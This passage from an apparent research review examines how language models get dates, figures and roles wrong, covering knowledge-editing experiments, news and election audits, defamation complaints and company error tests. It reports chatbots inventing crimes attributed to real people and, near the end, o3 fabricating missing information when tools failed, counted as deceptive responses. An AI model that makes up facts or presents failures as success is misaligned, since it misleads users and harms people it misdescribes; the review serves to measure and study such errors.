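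The only direct evidence on figures comes from a grounded task, the financial summaries. Models there seem to fabricate figures because they have learned a pattern for what a summary should contain, and the risk is greatest when the source text has nothing to fill it. These experiments did not test whether fine-tuning on unfamiliar figures also damages a model's memory of vote totals or populations.

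The evidence on roles is less specific. The 2024 experiment held back seven kinds of question, six of them about authors, owners, founders and similar roles, and combined accuracy on the seven fell. But the results don't show how much each role contributed to the fall, or whether the model wrongly named a better-known person, a former office-holder or someone unconnected with the subject.

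## Editing experiments: whether rewriting single facts damages others

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling ones it learned earlier. Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time, which should limit such losses. Suppose a model names Edwin Harrowgate as treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary, a post he held from 1900 to 1910, and a developer wants it to name his successor, Clara Venn. The edit should also change every answer that depends on who the treasurer is.

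### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, they first added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points, and most of that recovery seemed to come from the feed-forward layers there.

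ROME treats one of these layers as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and a value is a list of numbers that carries what the model has learned about it. The layer multiplies the key *k* by its weight matrix *W* to get the value *Wk*. Changing the treasurer takes three steps:

1. ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Wexcombe Infirmary" and averages the activations at the last token, which gives the key *k*.
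2. It searches for a value *v* that makes the model complete "The treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary is" with "Clara Venn". A penalty discourages values that would change how the model completes "Wexcombe Infirmary is a".
3. It changes the weights so that *k* returns *v*:

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ ÷ (*u*ᵀ*k*)

The vector *u* is the key adjusted for the keys the layer commonly receives. The researchers estimated this adjustment from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*. For another subject with key *q*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times the ratio *u*ᵀ*q* ÷ *u*ᵀ*k*. If this ratio is 0.02 for a neighbouring hospital, the hospital's value moves by 2% of the change made for the infirmary. Subjects with keys similar to the infirmary's are therefore most at risk.

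The key represents the infirmary as a whole, not just its treasurer. A question about when the infirmary opened uses nearly the same key, so it also retrieves the altered value.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their version, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and calculates one update per layer for a whole batch of facts:

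change in *W* = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

*K* contains the keys of the new facts, and *R* contains the differences between the values those keys should return and the values they return now. *C* represents the keys already in use, scaled by how strongly the developer wants to protect old facts. ROME forces its key to return exactly *v*, whereas MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts to limit the damage to old ones.

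### The usual tests

Researchers usually test an edit with four kinds of question.

| Test | Example after the edit | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Who is the treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary? | Clara Venn |
| Paraphrase | Who looks after Wexcombe Infirmary's money? | Clara Venn |
| Unrelated facts | Who is the treasurer of a neighbouring hospital? | Same as before |
| Consequences | Where was the treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary born? | Venn's birthplace |

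The original ROME and MEMIT papers reported very good results on the tests they used. Both tested the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false edits. Single ROME edits succeeded in 99.9% of cases and carried over to paraphrases in 99.1%. On similar subjects, the model preferred the correct answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before the edit. After 10,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, the success rate was 98.9%, the rate for paraphrases was 88.6%, and the model preferred the correct answer on similar subjects 73.7% of the time.

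This measure of success is lenient because it requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

Passing the test is also weak evidence about what else the edited model will write. Meng, Bau and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a specialist in medicine. The edited model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, though the edit contained neither claim. The researchers warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false.

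### The predecessor and the dates of the term

An edit that replaces Harrowgate with Venn usually contains no dates. Afterwards, the model may name Venn correctly but have no basis for saying when she took office. It may also name her as treasurer in 1905, although Harrowgate held the post then.

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, tested this on 8,820 sequences of facts that changed over time, such as a country's head of government or, most often, a player's team. They started each sequence with a fact that GPT-J could recall, then edited the model to add the next one.

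| Question after one edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Current holder, with dates | 99.99% | 99.66% |
| Current holder, without dates | 81.64% | 75.31% |
| Former holder, with dates | 2.41% | 2.22% |
| "Previous" holder, without dates | 1.56% | 1.21% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of harm, because the model had been able to recall these former holders. The last row is harder to interpret, because the model must also work out who came before whom.

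Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *PRISM Edit*. In Llama 3 8B, the layers that editing changes represent a subject almost identically whether the question mentions an old date or a new one. The model takes the date into account only in later layers. Both questions therefore retrieve the same value from the edited layers, and ordinary editing fits that value to the new answer alone.

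They call this a geometric limit, which may be too strong. The representations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, but two equally long vectors with a similarity of exactly 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of their length. In principle, a large enough weight change could separate the representations, though it would probably disturb other facts.

One remedy is to search for a single value that works in several contexts. It should produce Venn when the context gives a recent date or no date, and Harrowgate when the context gives an earlier one. On Llama 3, this method scored 23.3 points higher on consistency across dates than the best earlier method. Its score was still only 74 in one analysis, so it reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

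### Correcting errors that models really make

Most of these edits replace a fact the model already gets right. Correcting a hallucination is a different task, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for it, HalluEditBench, in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*. They have since revised the benchmark. They turned Wikidata entries into questions and kept only those that a model answered wrongly, so every editing method starts with a success score of zero. They then sampled about 2,000 of these errors for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

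They scored seven editing methods on five aspects:

- **Success.** FT-M, a form of fine-tuning restricted to one layer, corrected only about 60% of the errors of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. ROME and MEMIT generally did better, and methods that leave the weights alone did best.
- **Other forms of the question.** Most methods helped only slightly with paraphrased, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and some made the answers worse.
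- **Consequences.** On questions that required up to five further steps of reasoning, most edited models did worse than the unedited ones.
- **Unrelated facts.** On Llama 3 8B and Mistral, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged.
- **Resistance to challenge.** When a user kept disputing the new answer, Llama 2 soon gave way. ROME and MEMIT edits held up well in the other two models.

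The 40% figure looks much worse than the original results for ROME, partly because the questions are different. Huang and colleagues asked about the edited subject, for example who runs OpenAI after an edit changing who its chief scientist is. The earlier test used questions about other subjects, whose keys overlap less with the edited subject's key. Huang and colleagues also counted any changed answer as damage, even if the old answer was wrong.

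Huang and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks overstated success because they didn't check whether the model was wrong to begin with. Before editing, Llama 2 7B already answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three of these benchmarks correctly. But this can't be the main reason, because FT-M scored practically 100% on all three, so it must have fixed nearly every wrong answer too.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a better explanation in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They found that earlier researchers had given models parts of the correct answer during testing. Suppose the right year is 1874, written as the tokens "18", "7" and "4", and the edited model writes "18" and then "6". The old procedure replaced the "6" with "7" before the model wrote the last token. If the model then wrote "4", it scored two out of three, even though its answer would have started with 186 in ordinary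 use.

The old procedure also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, so it ignored any text after that point. One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the old procedure would have scored only "April 1st". When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some of the extra text only repeated the right name, so not all of these failures are false statements.

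Yang and colleagues found that, under realistic conditions, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama 2's errors, compared with about 96% in earlier work. A single edit had only minor side effects, but they tested for these with questions about unrelated subjects, such as when London's clock tower was built. Their results therefore don't contradict other researchers' finding that edits damaged other facts about the same subject.

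### Conflicts between related edits

Problems also arise when a second edit should overrule the first. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) edited a model to output Jacques as Marie's husband, then Maurice as Jacques's wife. The second edit should have removed the marriage between Marie and Jacques, but with ROME and MEMIT it changed the probability of that claim by less than 2%. When the second edit instead used the same subject and relation as the first, ROME cut the probability of the old claim by more than 90%.

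This happens because the methods use different keys for "Marie" and "Jacques". Meng, Bau and colleagues had already noted that ROME changes a fact in one direction only. A developer who edits a model to name Venn as the infirmary's treasurer may need a separate edit before the model mentions the infirmary when asked about Venn's career.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also took facts with several correct answers, such as the schools a person attended, replaced one correct answer with a wrong one, and then changed it back. After both edits with ROME, 67% to 79% of the other correct answers were less probable in GPT-J than before. Reversing an edit therefore does not restore the original model, though a lower probability doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Including several correct answers in the edit reduced the share to between 2% and 4%, but edits then succeeded less often.

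Conversation can reveal contradictions that single questions don't. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, took 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 chat with the edited model about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer first and then went back to the old one. In 22%, it withdrew the new answer without settling on either.

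Human annotators found hallucinations in 78% of the conversations. In 16%, the model described something real as fictional. For instance, it said the actress Ellie Kemper was a fictional character played by Elizabeth Banks.

Editing may not have caused all of these errors, since Llama 2 7B also hallucinates without it. The edits also inserted false statements, which related facts in the model contradicted. An edit that corrects a mistake might cause less confusion, but a real change of treasurer would still conflict with what the model had learned about Harrowgate as treasurer.

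### Thousands of edits in sequence

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, and their small side effects can accumulate. If each edit moved an unrelated value by 1% of its length in a random direction, 1,000 edits would move it by about 32%. If all the shifts pointed the same way, they would move it by ten times its length.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, and scored the results under realistic conditions. WISE and GRACE, the last two methods in the table, keep new facts in added memory modules.

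| Method | Success, single edits | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model forgot the new facts and could hardly answer anything else. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a similar decline in GPT-J, which slowly loses facts and then suddenly collapses.

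Making all the edits at once does much less damage than making them in sequence. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing still worked with 10,000 edits, while sequential MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not affect a sample of existing facts. Batch edits can still fail by realistic standards. When Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT 1,000 facts in one batch, it got fewer than 30% right.

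Newer methods allow more edits before a model collapses, at least in their developers' own tests. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to repeated edits disrupting a few dominant directions in the weight matrices that general abilities depend on. By protecting these directions, they largely preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

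An editing method that preserves a model's general abilities under one kind of edit may not do so under another. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE, which preserved general abilities through long series of short factual edits. When *ManiEdit* (2026) compared methods on edits written as free text, scores after editing with MOSE fell to near zero on three language tasks within 500 edits. The method proposed in *ManiEdit* kept scores close to their original level, but researchers with a competing method have yet to test it in the same way.

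In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not change. But on facts that Anand had not edited, it became worse at judging whether to trust its memory or a supplied document. It also became worse at telling which answers to give and which to withhold, while random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. Such a model could pass the usual tests and still state more false dates with confidence.

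Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance-level accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits, although every edit still counted as a success. Researchers who measure only the edited facts would miss this damage.

### Edits kept outside the weights

GRACE shows both the advantage and the weakness of storing edits separately. It keeps new values in a lookup table and uses them only when a question closely resembles an edited one. As a result, it left every unrelated answer intact in the 1,000-edit test but applied few of the edits.

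HalluEditBench seems to contradict this, since GRACE had the highest success scores there, but that is probably because it tested each edit with exactly the question used to make it. In a controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues, adding an instruction before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the lenient scoring. A developer who stored Venn's appointment this way might find that the model names her in answer to one question and Harrowgate in answer to the next.

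The simplest alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt. On HalluEditBench, this corrected most errors and was the only method that clearly helped with other forms of the question. It barely improved answers about consequences, however, and the model easily gave way when challenged. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in an older Llama 7B. After a user expressed doubt, a prompt-based method kept the new answer in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 16.9% for ROME and 24.2% for MEMIT. (Search also supplies new facts through the prompt, without anyone having to prepare each one.)

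*EngramEdit* (2026) changes only a separate memory of short word sequences inside the model. After 5,000 sequential edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. That is much better than the collapses seen with ROME and MEMIT, but the tasks don't test whether the model can still name the person who held a post before the edit.

A different approach teaches the model more than the bare fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that require reasoning from it. The model handled the consequences of new facts better than models edited with competing methods, and its MMLU score did not fall, but it gradually forgot some earlier edits over five batches. For a change of treasurer, such a story could include the date of Venn's appointment and her predecessor's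 name, which a ROME edit leaves out.

### Results for dates, figures and roles

Most of the direct evidence concerns roles, because editing benchmarks rely heavily on facts such as who holds a post or plays for a team, but the scores rarely distinguish one role from another. HalluEditBench, for example, reports results by field, such as business or geography. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, however, broke down MEMIT's results by 27 types of fact and found that the sport an athlete plays was hard to change with every method they tried.

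Dates appear mainly as context for questions about people, as in the tests about former office-holders. Yang and colleagues took some of their questions from SimpleQA, which includes many dates, but did not score dates separately. The ROME study did not investigate numerical knowledge, and the MEMIT study excluded mathematical knowledge and reasoning about time.

None of these studies reports separate error rates for dates, figures and roles. They also seldom record what a damaged model outputs instead of the correct answer, so it is unclear how often an edit leads to an invented year, a neighbouring year, or a blank or garbled reply. A useful test would be to correct the birth years of several hundred people in a model, then ask it for their ages at known events and for their relatives' birth years. This would show whether the model uses the new year in calculations and whether it wrongly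 gives that year for other people.

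## Deployed systems: audits, complaints and company measurements

Products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini can look up new facts on the web instead of depending on edits to a model's weights. People who test these products still find wrong dates, figures and roles, even though a chatbot with a search engine should have little trouble naming the current holder of a well-known post.

### News questions

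*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Working in 14 languages, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 audience questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities.

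In the study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, so the 45% is not a rate of factual errors. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of the answers, with rates from 18% to 22% across the four products. Accuracy covered names, numbers, dates, quotations and the relations between events, so the share of answers with a seriously wrong date, figure or role must be lower than 20%, but the study doesn't report it separately.

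Outdated information was one of the most common faults. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after both had left office. When a journalist asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result instead of the result from the previous month.

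Models answering from memory make similar errors about former office-holders, but search adds other possible causes. Sometimes the source is old. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. At other times the product misreports an accurate source. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to President Zelensky, although the page it cited had the right name. The model's memory may also contribute to errors. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's page on the Finnish broadcaster Yle for part of its answer about the pope, but that page doesn't contain the claim. A journalist who sees only an answer and its links can't tell which other pages the product retrieved, so the cause often remains unclear.

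The products did much worse on figures that change over time than on fixed ones. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Each question had roughly 90 answers. Yle's journalists noticed that the products often combined articles from different dates, which is a particular risk with disasters because early reports usually give lower tolls.

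Each broadcaster also told the products to use its own reports where possible. Few ordinary users give such an instruction, and it may have affected the sourcing and accuracy of the answers.

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that drop could be chance, since the BBC rated only 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The first round also used paid versions of three of the four products.

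The products declined to answer only 17 of all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that broadcasters had added. That is 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU also cites the monitoring company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. Models may therefore decline less often when they can search the web than when they rely on their training alone.

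EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in July 2026, when they described old versions of the products.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several chatbots also gave one rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations.

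Asking the same questions every day can catch errors that come and go, which an audit that asks each question once would catch or miss by luck. But 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots get figures wrong in general, and some were chosen because they are contested.

### Voter guides and election questions

Elections are a good test of dates and roles because an official record shows who is standing for which office. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. They asked for guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides.

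Some guides put real candidates in the wrong race. For an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and listed the Senate race as Curt Meier against Ana Cordova, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Other guides got the election year wrong. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri, and Amazon's Alexa listed Chuck Schumer's New York seat as up for election, though neither state had a Senate race in 2026. Senate terms last six years, so the correct year follows from when a senator last won.

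The most systematic results concern congressional districts. Of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 41 named the right one and 11 named a wrong one. The error rate is 11% of all guides, or 22% of those that named a district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually gave none. Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48% as an error rate, although those guides named no district at all.

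Sampling by county also gives rural areas much more weight than their share of the population, so these rates don't describe the average voter's experience.

Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to their source. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district and cited a small website that contained the same error. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner has since corrected the error. Because ChatGPT had reported the page accurately, comparing the answer only with its source would not have caught the error.

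Three other audits tested answers about elections. The nonprofit States United collected answers in six swing states, and CyberScoop reports the error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers Forum AI's test of four chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on the Dewey Square Group's study of seven chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of that study.

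| Audit | Time of test | Subject | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | News | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| States United | September–October 2025 | Voting and candidates | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% for Google AI, 8.2% for ChatGPT |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Washington Post | Published October 2026 | District for an address | Wrong district | 11% of guides, 22% of those naming one |
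| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |

The rates vary fivefold, probably more because the questions and grading differed than because the products got better or worse. A long answer has more chances to contain an error than a short one. The Dewey Square Group also judged how serious the errors were and found that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. In one case, Claude gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

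Products can also change during or just after an audit. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, while the study was running. Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after the Washington Post contacted the companies.

It is unclear how many people relied on such answers. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of voters said they had asked a chatbot.

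### True details and a false role

Complaints and lawsuits show how an error affects the person it concerns, which audits rarely do. In the best-known cases, a chatbot falsely linked a real person to a crime. None of the four men described below committed those crimes.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had blown the whistle on a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia for bribing foreign officials when he was the subsidiary's chief financial officer. According to The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits and as having been given 30 months in jail. Hood recalled that the names, dates and places in some paragraphs were "absolutely correct".

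In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on trials for years, entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot. It described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) explains that Copilot had attributed to him crimes whose trials he had covered. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

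In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the foundation had accused Mark Walters, a US radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzlement. Walters was never a party to the case (Cleary Gottlieb, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output*, 2025). He says ChatGPT then invented a full text of the lawsuit, with the wrong case number, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

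Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a father who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were invented. The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represents Holmen, states in its complaint that no one has ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons, and his home town is Trondheim, where the answer placed the murders. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to a real one between his sons.

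In each case, the chatbot combined true details with a false role. Hood's name appeared in reports about bribery, Bernklau's on articles about trials, and Walters's in writing about gun rights. These associations may explain why chatbots described Hood, a whistleblower, as a culprit and Bernklau, a reporter, as a defendant, but the public accounts contain no test of what happened inside the models. This explanation fits Holmen less well, because he was not a public figure. The correct details about him may have come from text about his family, or some may have been correct by chance.

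The true details also make the false ones more believable. An acquaintance who knew that Holmen came from Trondheim and had three sons could conclude from those details that the answer was about him and well informed.

These cases are not a representative sample of role errors. If a chatbot misstates someone's job, that person is unlikely to sue or even to find out. The cases show that false roles can harm people, but not that chatbots falsely assign criminal roles more often than harmless ones.

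### A false birthday

In April 2024 noyb filed another complaint, with the Austrian data protection authority, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date for the person's birthday instead of abstaining. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

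The singleton theory predicts this error for a birthday that is rare or missing in the training data, but OpenAI did not disclose what data the answers were based on. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company replied that it could not correct the date. It could block certain prompts, such as those with Schrems's name, but only by blocking all information about him.

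### How the cases ended

| Person | Action | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Announced a possible defamation suit in April 2023 | Dropped by early 2024 |
| Mark Walters | Sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 | Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Max Schrems | Data protection complaint, April 2024 | Pending in October 2026 |
| Martin Bernklau | Criminal complaint for slander, 2024 | Prosecutors rejected it |
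| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Data protection complaint, March 2025 | Pending in November 2026 |

None of the five has won a ruling against a chatbot's developer. Hood told The Courier that cost was a major reason for giving up. By then, OpenAI had corrected his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message. These changes would also have reduced any damages.

The judge in Walters's case found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, as Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) reports. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor recoverable damages, according to Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation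 liability* (2026) suggests that the argument about reasonable readers may become harder to sustain as people use AI for more everyday and professional decisions.

Futurism reports that German prosecutors rejected Bernklau's complaint because no real person had made the claims. Microsoft promised the Bavarian data protection authority that it would delete the false content. Ibrahim (May 2026) wrote in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had "initially failed", but gave no later result.

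Both of noyb's complaints have moved towards the Irish regulator, because OpenAI has a subsidiary in Ireland and EU rules give the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Irish regulator had taken up Schrems's complaint by January 2025. The regulator has led Holmen's since June 2025. In the Holmen complaint, noyb argued that the Irish office was mainly a sales operation with no real control over the model. Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the transfer to Ireland may have stalled European cases about ChatGPT more generally.

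According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, ChatGPT stopped producing the false story about Holmen after an update, a change noyb attributes to web search. Search may therefore have helped someone the model knew little about. It did not protect Bernklau, although the version of Copilot in his case was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A search for his name could have returned the articles that led to the confusion.

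Holmen and noyb also worry that the false information remains in the model. They want the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. The editing experiments suggest that accuracy would be hard to guarantee, since a correction can work for one wording of a question and fail for another.

### OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations

Companies have access to something outside auditors lack, which is a large number of real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the update of 6 August, compares ChatGPT's new models with the one they replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant. It uses three sets of prompts:

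- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts;
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model;
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, where errors could be especially costly.

A language model with web access looks for errors in the responses. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, reduced them by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the others.

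A 60% cut in wrong claims does not necessarily mean 60% fewer responses with an error. If responses contain 30 claims each, and every claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 79% of responses would contain an error. Lowering each claim's chance of being wrong to 2% would reduce that share to 45%, a drop of 42%. Lowering it from 1% to 0.4% would reduce the share from 26% to 11%, a drop of 56%.

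Reporting both rates also helps show whether an apparent improvement comes only from shorter responses. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on one of OpenAI's health tests, though slightly longer on another.

The user-flagged set probably favours new models because it consists of conversations in which older models failed. A new model with different weaknesses would avoid some of those errors without being more accurate overall. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about as much on the other two sets, so this bias can't explain most of its gain.

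OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so it warns that the rates don't reflect how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use. The grader may also miss errors or flag true claims that it can't confirm online. The results combine all kinds of factual error, so a model could have improved a lot on medical advice and very little on birthdays or job titles. They also don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol recalled more facts, read its sources more accurately or made fewer doubtful claims.

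## Trials of remedies: looking up, abstaining, answering less precisely and checking

Tests of single remedies show more clearly than OpenAI's overall error rates what each one gains and what it costs.

### Looking up

A model with search sends a query, reads some of the results and answers from them. Haas and colleagues say in one sentence, without giving scores, that this removes nearly all errors on SimpleQA Verified. Dates, numbers and people each account for about a fifth of the questions, so a model with a near-perfect total can have made few errors on any of them.

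But the benchmark's answers are unusually easy to look up. Each question came with at least two reference pages, the researchers removed or corrected questions on which sources disagreed, and the answers don't change over time. The questions and answers are also public, so a search could find the answer key itself. A question about Edwin Harrowgate might have only one relevant page, or none.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, compares longer answers with and without browsing. OpenAI asked its models for biographies of notable people and explanations of concepts. Another model, o3, listed the factual claims in each response and checked them online. The table gives the share of claims with errors, as read from the report's charts.

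| Model | Biographies, no browsing | Biographies, browsing | Concepts, no browsing | Concepts, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Without browsing, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than a third of its biographical claims wrong. When OpenAI turned browsing on, that error rate fell by 86%, and the other three models' rates fell by about three quarters. Browsing made much less difference to explanations of concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with it. This makes sense if search helps most with arbitrary facts, since biographies are full of dates and roles. At these rates, gpt-5-thinking would average nearly two errors per 50-claim biography without browsing, and one error in every two biographies with browsing.

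These tests may miss some errors because the model and the grader both search the web. If both find the same false page, the grader marks the error as correct. The biographies are also about well-known people. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, so search should matter much more for obscure people than the biographies suggest.

Errors can still enter at several points in a search:

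- The model may use the wrong source, such as a page about a cricketer called Edwin Harrowgate, or an AI-generated page like the one that misled ChatGPT about Burke County.
- The page may be out of date. An old staff list would name Harrowgate as treasurer after Clara Venn had replaced him.
- The model may miscopy a number, turning £12,000 into £1,200, or replace it with one from memory.
- The search itself may fail. When OpenAI disabled tools such as browsing or made them return error codes, it classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, for example because the model made up the missing information. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 11%, after training that rewarded it for admitting failure.

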